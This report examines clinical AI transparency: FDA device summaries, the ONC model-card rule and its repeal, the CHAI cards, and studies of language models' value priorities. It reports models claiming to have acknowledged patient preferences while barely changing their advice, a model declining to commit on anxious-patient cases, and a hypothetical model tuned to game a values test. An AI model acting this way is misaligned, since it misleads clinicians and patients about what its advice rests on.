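|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |

The sixth principle, which asks for responsive and sustainable AI, received in-depth discussion in only 6% of all the papers.

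The fall in accountability is the most striking result. Only three of the 44 papers by tool developers discussed in depth who would answer for a mistake. Transparency fell less, perhaps because a developer can improve it alone by adding a method that explains the model's outputs. Deciding who is to blame requires others, such as a hospital, an insurer and probably a lawyer.

Ihaddouchen and colleagues conclude that developers acknowledged the principles but rarely put them into practice. Their coding supports the first claim better than the second. A discussion coded as in-depth could describe a change to the study's methods or just be a long argument, so the percentages do not show how often developers acted on the principles. The sample also makes the field look better than it is, because a paper that ignored all six principles could not be included.

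The review is more informative about how far the tools had progressed. The reviewers placed each one on a nine-step scale from identifying a problem to full use in the clinic. Of the 44 tools, 31 had reached step four or lower, 12 were at the stage of validating a model, and one was running in real time without affecting anyone's care. These tools could not yet have changed clinical practice, even if their developers took every principle seriously.

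WHO's guidance does not seem to have broadened the discussion either. Papers covered an average of two principles in depth both before and after WHO published it in 2021. This before-and-after comparison is limited because much else happened in those years, including the arrival of ChatGPT. But if the guidance had led researchers to consider more of its principles, the average would probably have risen.

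### What makers disclose about devices and predictive tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and files a public summary of its evidence.

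These summaries often give little detail. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the documents for 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Fewer than half included detailed results of performance studies. A hospital with many elderly patients could not tell from most of these summaries whether the device had been tested on elderly people.

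In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Michael Craige cites a 2025 analysis in which most 510(k) summaries lacked details of study design, sample size and demographic make-up. He adds that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared devices. Craige heads a company called Precoh and argues for more disclosure, but the analysis is consistent with the earlier count.

A test missing from a summary may still have been done. Makers submit more to the FDA than they publish, and the 510(k) route does not normally require a randomised trial. For example, a maker may have tested its device on 500 patients over 75 and left them out of the summary. For a buyer, this is much the same as no testing, because the buyer cannot use results that stay in a confidential file.

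Many predictive tools in hospitals never go through FDA review because they come as part of the electronic health record. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared the documentation for 12 prediction models from Epic, a large American vendor of health records, with 15 published guidelines on what such documentation should contain. Together, the guidelines listed 220 different items. The documentation for the typical model included about two-fifths of the items that applied to it. No law required Epic to follow the guidelines, and few companies would voluntarily report that much about a product. The study shows what buyers could read before the government required any disclosure.

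### The rule that required 31 answers

The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A change to the certification criteria can therefore reach nearly every hospital.

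ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule in December 2023. From January 2025, if certified software included a tool that predicted, for example, which patients would develop sepsis or return to hospital, it had to offer users 31 pieces of information about that tool, called source attributes. People soon called the full set a "model card" or "nutrition label". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main attributes: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data behind it, its performance, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to look for possible harms from each tool and reduce them, a duty the rule called intervention risk management.

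The rule set no minimum score for accuracy or fairness. A developer could comply by disclosing that a tool performed badly, and ONC left buyers to decide how to respond.

For example, a hospital where most patients are over 75 might consider buying a sepsis alert. The label shows that the developer trained the tool on adults aged 18 to 65 at three city hospitals and has tested it nowhere else. The hospital's AI committee can refuse the tool or insist on a trial with its own patients first. Without the label, the committee might discover the problem only after the alert had missed several cases.

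In that example, a committee reads the label, and parts of the rule are consistent with that. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" choose which tools to activate. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the information could also appear behind a click or on a linked page. A busy doctor could easily miss it there. But ONC promoted the label to doctors too. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a guide from the month before the rule took effect, told them that the new requirements would support their access to information that could help them, for example, comply with a separate federal rule against discrimination in decision-support tools.

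### Why the agency withdrew it

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the labels, which had been compulsory for almost a year. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software and revised seven more, including the one on decision support. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the revised criterion would no longer require developers to supply source attributes or carry out the risk management.

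ONC gave two reasons in the proposal, which Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes. First, it had "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency requirements had "led to positive impacts on patient care", such as someone removing a deficient or untested algorithm, or testing one on local data. Second, it now doubted that transparency would bring the savings and benefits it had expected in 2023.

The public could comment until 27 February 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the labels opposed removing them, and that some argued the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal, finalising HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 and publishing it two days later. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the general effective date at 60 days after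 publication, and the label requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that under the final rule, developers no longer have to display the source attributes or keep them up to date. The rule also ends certification audits of how developers manage a tool's risks, including drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change.

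By then the agency had expanded its case, arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that also suggests buying shares in the health-record vendor Oracle, adds that the requirements applied to relatively few developers. The vendors' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but its short statement does not mention the labels.

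The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. This figure says little about what the labels cost. It is the present value of saving $108.1 million every year for ever, with future savings discounted at 7% a year:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

The small difference is probably rounding. More importantly, the total covers the whole rule, which removes 14 criteria and revises seven, including many unrelated to AI. Anyone weighing the labels' benefits against their costs would need to know the labels' share of the savings.

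### Unused paperwork or an unfinished experiment

The labels can be read as a clear case of means–ends decoupling, in which vendors built the screens, filled in the fields and passed the audits, but patients got the same care as before. If so, ONC did what critics of empty compliance usually ask for. It checked whether a transparency rule was changing decisions, found no sign that it was, and stopped making companies spend money on complying.

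The criticism of the labels has some merit. A vendor could fill in the fairness box with "Our team considered fairness throughout development", and a hospital could file the label unread. By the end of the comment period, defenders of the labels had had more than a year to identify a hospital that rejected a bad tool because of its label. If many such cases existed, it is a little surprising that ONC could still describe the public evidence as missing.

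On the other reading, ONC withdrew the labels before anyone could learn whether they worked. The labels had been compulsory for less than 12 months when ONC wrote that it had no evidence of benefit. Many hospitals would have spent that year using tools they had contracted for before the labels existed, so the labels could hardly have influenced those purchases. A hospital that turns down a sepsis alert also has no particular reason to publish that decision, so one would expect a lack of public evidence in the first year whether or not the labels were useful.

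The evidence on use has a more basic weakness. It counts how often doctors open labels, which is a poor measure of a label's effect because the people who choose a hospital's tools may read them too. Suppose a hospital has 500 doctors and one AI committee. None of the doctors opens the label for a new alert, but a committee member reads it, notices that the developer never tested the alert on patients over 75, and persuades the hospital not to switch it on. A log of how often doctors opened the label would show zero use, although the label had affected every patient the alert would have covered. The Regulatory Review made a similar objection before the rule was final, arguing that the labels gave hospital buyers a standard way to compare vendors and that without them each hospital would have to investigate every algorithm itself.

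ONC's focus on doctors was partly excusable, because it had told them in 2024 that the labels would help them. But commenters corrected this focus, and ONC had eight months between the end of the comment period and the final rule. It could easily have used that time to survey a few dozen hospital committees about which tools they had refused or tested locally after reading a label.

The agency's decision to drop the labels is harder to defend given how it treated the privacy and security criteria. It had planned to drop all 13 of those too, but abandoned that plan after most commenters objected. Providers feared that they would have to check whether the protections existed. Gayed reports that small and rural hospitals worried most, because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. Gayed defends the different outcomes by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security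 themselves, whereas the market can decide how a vendor explains its AI. But a rural hospital is no better able to inspect a vendor's training data than its encryption. If hospitals' weak bargaining power was a good reason to keep the security criteria, it was also a reason to keep the labels.

The two authorities that ONC pointed to also leave gaps. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, leaving only the nondiscrimination rule. That rule covers only discrimination, and a sepsis alert that misses cases equally often in every group could be useless without discriminating against anyone. To comply, hospitals also need to know something about how their tools work, and ONC had described the labels in its own guide as a help with that.

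On balance, the first reading fits doctors at the bedside, who probably got little from the labels. The second fits the hospitals that buy the tools, though whether the labels helped them is still an open question. It will be harder to answer because vendors will soon be free to remove the labels.

### The voluntary card

Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to write these into their purchase contracts and require them again with every model update. Hospitals that don't want to draft their own list can use the model card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies.

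CHAI designed its card partly to help developers meet HTI-1, so its contents overlap with the rule's requirements. The card first gives basic facts, such as the developer's name and whether a regulator has cleared the product, and then the intended use, the intended users and patients, and the settings where people should not use the tool. A warnings section covers known risks and biases. A "trust ingredients" section covers the type of model, the data, steps to reduce bias, maintenance plans, and who paid for the work.

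The most demanding part of the card covers results. The developer has to report something on each of usefulness, fairness and safety. For each measure, the developer must explain what it was trying to show, what the result was, how to interpret it, what data the test used, and why the test was suitable. This part is harder to fill with pleasant generalities than a box marked "fairness" would be. If a developer writes "equal error rates for men and women", for example, readers can ask why it did not compare older and younger patients.

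The developer chooses which measures to report on the card, and can try several kinds of fairness and report the one that looks best. The card has no pass mark, and the person who fills it in usually works for the company that sells the tool. Most importantly, filling it in is voluntary, and the vendors with the most to hide have little reason to do it. A large university hospital can refuse to buy a tool without a card, but a rural hospital with only one possible supplier may have to accept whatever that supplier chooses to reveal.

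### Reading between the boxes

A committee can still learn a good deal from a self-serving card. Suppose the maker of the sepsis alert completes one and reports that the tool catches 85% of cases overall, but gives no separate figure for patients over 75. The omission does not prove that the tool fails older people, but the committee would know to ask how well it works for them. Under maintenance, the maker promises to monitor the tool "regularly", which is too vague to enforce because it does not specify how often. The hospital could enforce a promise to test the tool on its own patients every three months and to switch it off if it catches fewer than 75% of cases.

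Old versions are worth keeping too. If last year's card describes the tool as "validated at 12 hospitals" and this year's says "evaluated at 12 hospitals", the committee can ask why the word changed. The researchers who studied OpenAI found a small example by comparing archived copies of the company's website. OpenAI first tagged its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment", and later as just "Safety". An edit like this is a reason to check whether conduct has changed, though it may just as easily be tidying up.

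None of this information shows how a tool is used on the ward. The sepsis card could be complete, specific and accurate even if nurses silence the alert because it goes off 40 times a night, and a tool that saves lives could have a nearly blank card. Someone has to watch what the tool and the people around it do. The proposed Values In the Model labels would help somewhat, by reporting how a system resolves conflicts between values in test cases instead of what its maker believes in. Hospitals can also run their own checks. The sepsis committee could start by counting how many alerts the nurses acted on last month, which the vendor could not have included on the card.

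## Tests of whether clinical language models act on patients' values

In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026), Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues proposed a Values In the Model (VIM) label, which would describe what a clinical AI system recommends when values conflict. The example of the man with back pain comes from the same article. A model card can give a tool's purpose, data and accuracy without showing whether the tool leans towards surgery or waiting.

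Developers would supply part of the label by disclosing whether they had designed or trained the system to take a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital that earns more by providing more care. The rest would come from testing the system on a library of short patient cases, called vignettes, to see whether it tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment and whether it puts a patient's wishes above preventing harm. The label would also distinguish recommendations that serve a payment model from trade-offs made for an individual patient.

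One vignette concerns a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements and has not eaten more in 24 hours, although her weight has been stable since admission. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% emphasised the duty to protect her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Answers from 14 language models were also divided. Some recommended forcing treatment, others recommended deferring to the patient or watchful waiting, and some mentioned legal liability.

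Nobody can give a model an accuracy score on a case like this, so the library would record how different groups answer. Clinicians, patients, insurers, hospital leaders, public health experts, ethicists and policymakers would help validate the cases. A label might then show that a model's answers match those of most insurers in 80% of cases but those of most patients in only 55% (both figures are invented). The proposal recommends this over training models on more health records, because those records reflect hospitals' incentives and doctors' guesses about what patients wanted.

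In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) called for an international effort that would include a Clinical Decision Dynamics Study of what laypeople and professionals decide in many clinical situations, and what they think people should decide. According to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the project aims to test models in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and to find out whether developers can adjust the models to local values.

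A model that agrees with most patients could still fail a patient who disagrees with the majority, so doctors would also need to know whether its advice changes when a patient says what matters to them.

### Acknowledging a preference and acting on it

Basu tested this in the small experiment that found different default levels of aggressiveness in GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The experiment also included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Software picked out 22 usable cases from 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Basu tested the models on two of these cases. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

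Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements from the patient. The statements came in opposing pairs on six subjects: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. In one statement, the patient says, "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." With two cases and four models, there were 104 trials.

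In each trial the model returned a recommendation, its 1-to-5 aggressiveness rating, and a true-or-false field for whether it had acknowledged the patient's values. Basu calculated four measures from the answers:

- The default value orientation is the model's average rating when the patient states no preference.
- The value sensitivity index is the size of the shift away from that default, divided by 4, the largest shift a five-point scale allows.
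- The directional concordance rate is the share of statements that moved the rating the expected way. It uses only the eight statements for which Basu had predicted a direction.
- The value acknowledgment rate is the share of trials with a stated preference in which the model marked the patient's values as acknowledged.

Claude's default rating, for example, was 2. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects, the rating rose to an average of 4. The value sensitivity index for that statement is therefore (4 − 2) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The averages over all 12 statements were lower:

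| Model | Default aggressiveness | Average shift, in points | Value sensitivity index | Statements with the expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.274 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.177 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.156 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.130 | 5 of 8 |

All four models marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every trial with a stated preference, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu describes this shift as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the study's own index gives 13% to 27%. The lower figures seem to come from dividing by 4 twice.

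The correction leaves a gap between acknowledging a value and acting on it, but that gap may be smaller than it looks. The instructions required every model to integrate stated preferences into its reasoning, so a perfect acknowledgment rate is about as informative as a ticked "preferences discussed" box. The index is also calculated as if every rating could move four points. Claude's rating started at 2, so a patient's preference for the safest option could lower it by at most one point, and it fell by half a point on average. Claude's and Gemini's ratings both moved much further for patients who wanted to take risks or live longer, perhaps because the ratings had more room to rise than to fall.

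In some trials, the model may have been right not to change its rating. Gemini's rating stayed the same for the patient who put quality of life first, and Basu's measure counts that as a failure. But Gemini was already recommending cautious treatment, which may have been what that patient wanted.

A bigger problem is that the models rated their own recommendations, and no independent clinician scored those recommendations. A model could replace a procedure with physical therapy and leave its rating at 3, or change the rating and recommend the same procedure. With only two cases and one attempt at each, the ranking of the models could easily change. DeepSeek's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software could not read three of its answers and two of its eight successes are based on a single case.

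Basu then tried six changes to the instructions on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. One told the model to list the patient's values and explain how each had affected the decision. With this change, the model's value sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.167 to 0.146, which amounts to one point in total across the 12 statements. Two other changes each raised the number of expected shifts from four of eight to five. One made the model score each treatment option against several criteria, including its fit with the patient's values, and the other made the model state its own default leanings first.

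None of these effects was statistically significant. A company might still add the list of values to reassure buyers, who would have more to read about the patient's wishes but, on this evidence, would get no better advice.

### Inferring priorities from choices

Requiring a model to choose between options makes it harder for the model to give a flattering account of its values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, built a test called ValuePrism from 50 dilemmas, each with two options that a reasonable doctor could defend. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain and might survive with serious disability. The parents want treatment to continue. The doctor must either insert a new line and keep the baby on a ventilator, or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care.

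GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Twenty-five American physicians then answered every case once. In January 2026, twelve models each answered every case ten times, which produced 6,000 responses.

To find out which values lay behind the choices, the researchers tagged each option +1 if it promoted one of the four principles of medical ethics, −1 if it violated it, and 0 if neither applied. They then fitted this formula to each model's answers:

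log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

Here p is the share of times the model chose the first option. Each Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's for one principle: autonomy (A), beneficence (B), nonmaleficence (N) or justice (J). Each w is the weight the model gives that principle. The left side is the log-odds of choosing the first option, which is zero when the model picks each option half the time.

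Suppose the first option respects a patient's refusal of treatment but exposes her to harm, and the second does the reverse. Autonomy then has a difference of 2 and nonmaleficence a difference of −2. If a model's weights are 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for nonmaleficence, the log-odds are 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the model should choose the first option about 65% of the time. The researchers worked in the other direction. They knew the choices and the tags, and looked for the weights that best explained all 50 cases together. Finally, they rescaled the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

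| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Physicians varied widely, with autonomy shares from about 17% to 81%. Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range, defined as the distance from the pooled profile within which 95% of individual physicians fell. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, each gave autonomy a share of less than 13%. OpenAI partly funded the research, and its model, GPT-5.2, was the furthest from the physicians.

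These percentages are imprecise. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, they agreed with one another only 59% of the time, and using their tags changed the top value for six of the 12 models. The ranking of models by how much they differed from the physician panel was more stable. The evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from the panel is therefore stronger than the evidence that it puts beneficence first. The panel members were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and no patients took part. A model could match the panel closely and still give patients' wishes less weight than patients would.

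ValuePrism also offers a better look at the gap Basu described. The models' written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, covering 86% of the relevant values on average. The researchers then tested three models on cases with the value-laden phrases rewritten. Rewording the phrases while keeping their meaning changed fewer than 9% of the answers, compared with 3% when they reran the same text. Reversing the meaning, for example by having a patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%.

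The models were responding to the values in a case as well as its wording, but more than three-quarters of their answers stayed the same after a reversal. This test provides stronger evidence than a self-assigned rating because it shows whether the recommendation changed. The unchanged answers do not prove that the models ignored patients, because some of the phrases concerned matters other than the patient's wishes, and a good doctor will sometimes give the same advice to a patient who hoped for something else.

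### One model and many doctors

In about 80% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The physicians split much more, with neither option winning more than 70% of their votes in 24 of the 50 cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

This contrast comes partly from the design. Each physician answered once, so nobody knows whether one doctor asked ten times would be as consistent. A doctor's firm views are not usually a problem, though, because each doctor sees only some of the patients.

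Suppose 1,000 women are in the position of the patient with anorexia. If their doctors act on the duties that clinicians emphasised in that case, 470 women keep their choice and 530 get a feeding tube. A model that always recommends the tube would recommend it to all 1,000. Two doctors picked at random would disagree about half the time (2 × 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.50), so a second opinion could change the recommendation, but a woman who asks the same model again will almost certainly get the same answer. Chandak and colleagues call this uniformity a "deployment monoculture". They found no sign that the 12 models were less varied than the physicians as a group, but a patient usually encounters only the model that the hospital bought.

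Variation among doctors is also unfair, since a patient's treatment can depend on who is on duty. A consistent model could be an improvement if patients had seen and accepted its priorities, but at present few patients could find out what those priorities are.

A randomised trial suggests that a consistent slant in a chatbot's advice affects the care patients receive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied more than 10,000 visits to a large Chinese public hospital and gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservations about 95% of the time.

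Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on actual users was probably several times larger. Patients with access also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice.

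Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' fear of liability, because a harmful drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. That is plausible, but the trial compared having a chatbot with not having one, so it cannot show what caused the slant or whether patients were better off. Fewer antibiotics may well be good for a hospital that overprescribes them. The finding that matters for the label is that a slant nobody had announced to patients changed what doctors prescribed.

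### Problems with putting values on a label

A model's priorities may depend too much on context for a label to summarise them. Basu found that GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. With only one case from each field, the difference might reflect the patients rather than the specialties. Context also mattered in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), where models chose options that favoured autonomy or beneficence more often when an individual or a medical team was deciding than when a committee was.

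The phrasing of a request can also change a model's answer. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three chatbots on 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms. None of the chatbots hedged when the prompt described the patient in the third person, but when the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit to a recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases. A label based only on third-person vignettes would not have shown this difference. Basu proposes separate labels for each clinical field. That seems right, but covering 20 specialties and two ways of asking would make a label long.

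Instructions are a harder problem because a buyer can change them after the test. When GPT-4 answered as an insurer, it gave different advice about the boy whose family wanted growth hormone, and an insurer could add a similar instruction to a product that already has its label. *MedConstBench* (2026) offers a way to measure the effect of such instructions by putting the same ethical questions to a model with no added policy and then under three written "constitutions", each with a different emphasis. A tester could do the same with a hospital's instructions.

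Instructions may also fail to produce the values a hospital wants. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) asked three models which of two patients a doctor should see first, for 200 pairs of invented patients. Kohane's own decisions served as the standard. Agreement was poor, between 0.17 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Kohane then gave each model 100 more of these decisions as examples, agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for GPT-4o, but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and from 0.17 to 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

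Those models are now old, the scores varied widely between runs, and one doctor is a narrow standard. A hospital that writes "follow our values" into a prompt should still check the answers. Under the VIM proposal, developers would be asked to disclose any viewpoint they have built in. This partly deals with the problem but would not cover an instruction that the buyer adds later, so it would be sensible to label the product as installed, including its instructions, and to test it again when those instructions change.

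Model updates can also make a label out of date. In July 2026 Chandak and colleagues ran their 50 cases on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with GPT-5.2, its autonomy share roughly doubled to 12%, its justice share fell from 14% to 6%, and its usual recommendation differed in six cases. The newer model fell just inside the physicians' range, so a hospital relying on the old label would have had the wrong warning within about six months.

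If researchers publish their vignettes, future models will probably train on them and may reproduce the published answers without using the same priorities elsewhere. The proponents of the VIM label acknowledge this risk and plan to refresh the library periodically. That will be expensive if physicians continue to reject more than half of the draft cases, and new cases make it harder to compare this year's label with last year's. The ValuePrism team published its cases and code so that others could check the work, but publication also makes those 50 cases less useful for testing later models.

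A developer could also tune a model to the test on purpose. Suppose the developer learns that a high autonomy score helps sales, and trains the model to defer to the patient whenever a prompt contains a formal dilemma with two numbered options. The score improves, but when a doctor types "back pain, three weeks, wants a scan", the advice is the same as before. The developer could then use the label for value-washing. Secret test cases would make this harder, and the proponents also want logs of what systems do in real use, recorded with a protocol like the one in *A global log for medical AI* (2025).

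Even an imperfect label might be better than none. Rebecca Brendel, a physician and ethicist at Harvard who took part in the 2025 meeting on the testing framework, said doctors, patients and health systems are "operating in the dark" about the values in AI. A hospital choosing between two products would learn something by running both on the same 50 cases under its own instructions, even if the percentages were rough. The label would be much less useful as a promise to patients, because it describes how a system responds to cases about invented patients.

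Basu reports that, according to the proposal, no existing organisation combines the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to run the tests. Funding could also be a problem, because a body that labels companies' products should not depend on those companies for its budget. Harvard Medical School (2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Palantir and the health AI company Abridge among the meeting's supporters, though that does not make the proposal suspect.

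As of early December 2026, no clinical product appears to carry a VIM label. Basu's planned larger study does not seem to have appeared either. It would use 20 to 30 cases and repeated runs, and clinicians would score the recommendations without knowing which model wrote them. Their scores could show whether the small shifts in the pilot came from changes in the models' advice or only from how the models rated it.

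## Experiments on codes, checklists and human review

Organisations often rely on their staff to put declared values into practice. They give developers a code of ethics to read, give surgical teams a checklist to complete, or ask doctors to approve an AI's recommendations. Researchers have studied all three measures, and the better studies compare people's decisions with those they would probably have made without the measure.

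### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.

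Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether students looked at the code, and excluding the two who barely did so did not change the result. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

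The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one answer in ten. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general statement. Participants only reported what they would do, with no manager or deadline pushing them toward a less ethical choice. Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code and two that found no significant effect, including the one they were replicating.

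Knowing about a news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, a hospital might do better to teach its developers about the old kidney equation than to give them a principle of fairness.

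### The surgical checklist

A checklist can be more demanding than a code because it specifies particular actions at particular moments. The best-studied example in medicine is the 19-item WHO Surgical Safety Checklist, introduced in 2008. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, for example, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the likely difficulties, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics needed to prevent infection.

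*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Each hospital had a local project leader, support from management, and feedback on its weaknesses. The research team also supplied a training video and visited every site.

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital introduced its checklist with one afterwards.

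A Norwegian trial in 2009 and 2010 had a stronger design. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, a few weeks apart (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*). They compared specialties that had started using it with those still waiting, which helps rule out the possibility that care was improving everywhere anyway.

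| Study | Hospitals | Cases before and after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8, in eight countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101, in Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2, in Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

Each study counted different things as complications, so the complication rates are not comparable between studies. The changes within each study matter more. Deaths fell significantly only in the eight-hospital study. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that includes a modest benefit but not a halving of deaths.

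### Why Ontario saw so little change

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes on the checklist without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

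A Danish video study suggests that the doubt was reasonable. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the electronic records. On average, the records showed 89% of the checklist items as done, but on the videos staff dealt with only 47%. The check before the first cut had eight items and typically took about 42 seconds. The study covered a single operating room, and the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud, so staff may have done some of the others silently. But much of the list's purpose is to get the team talking, and the tick, like the "preferences discussed" box, had become a poor proxy for that conversation.

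Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist for only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients but not for the rest. This difference probably exaggerates the checklist's benefit, because a team rushing a dying patient into surgery has less time to complete it.

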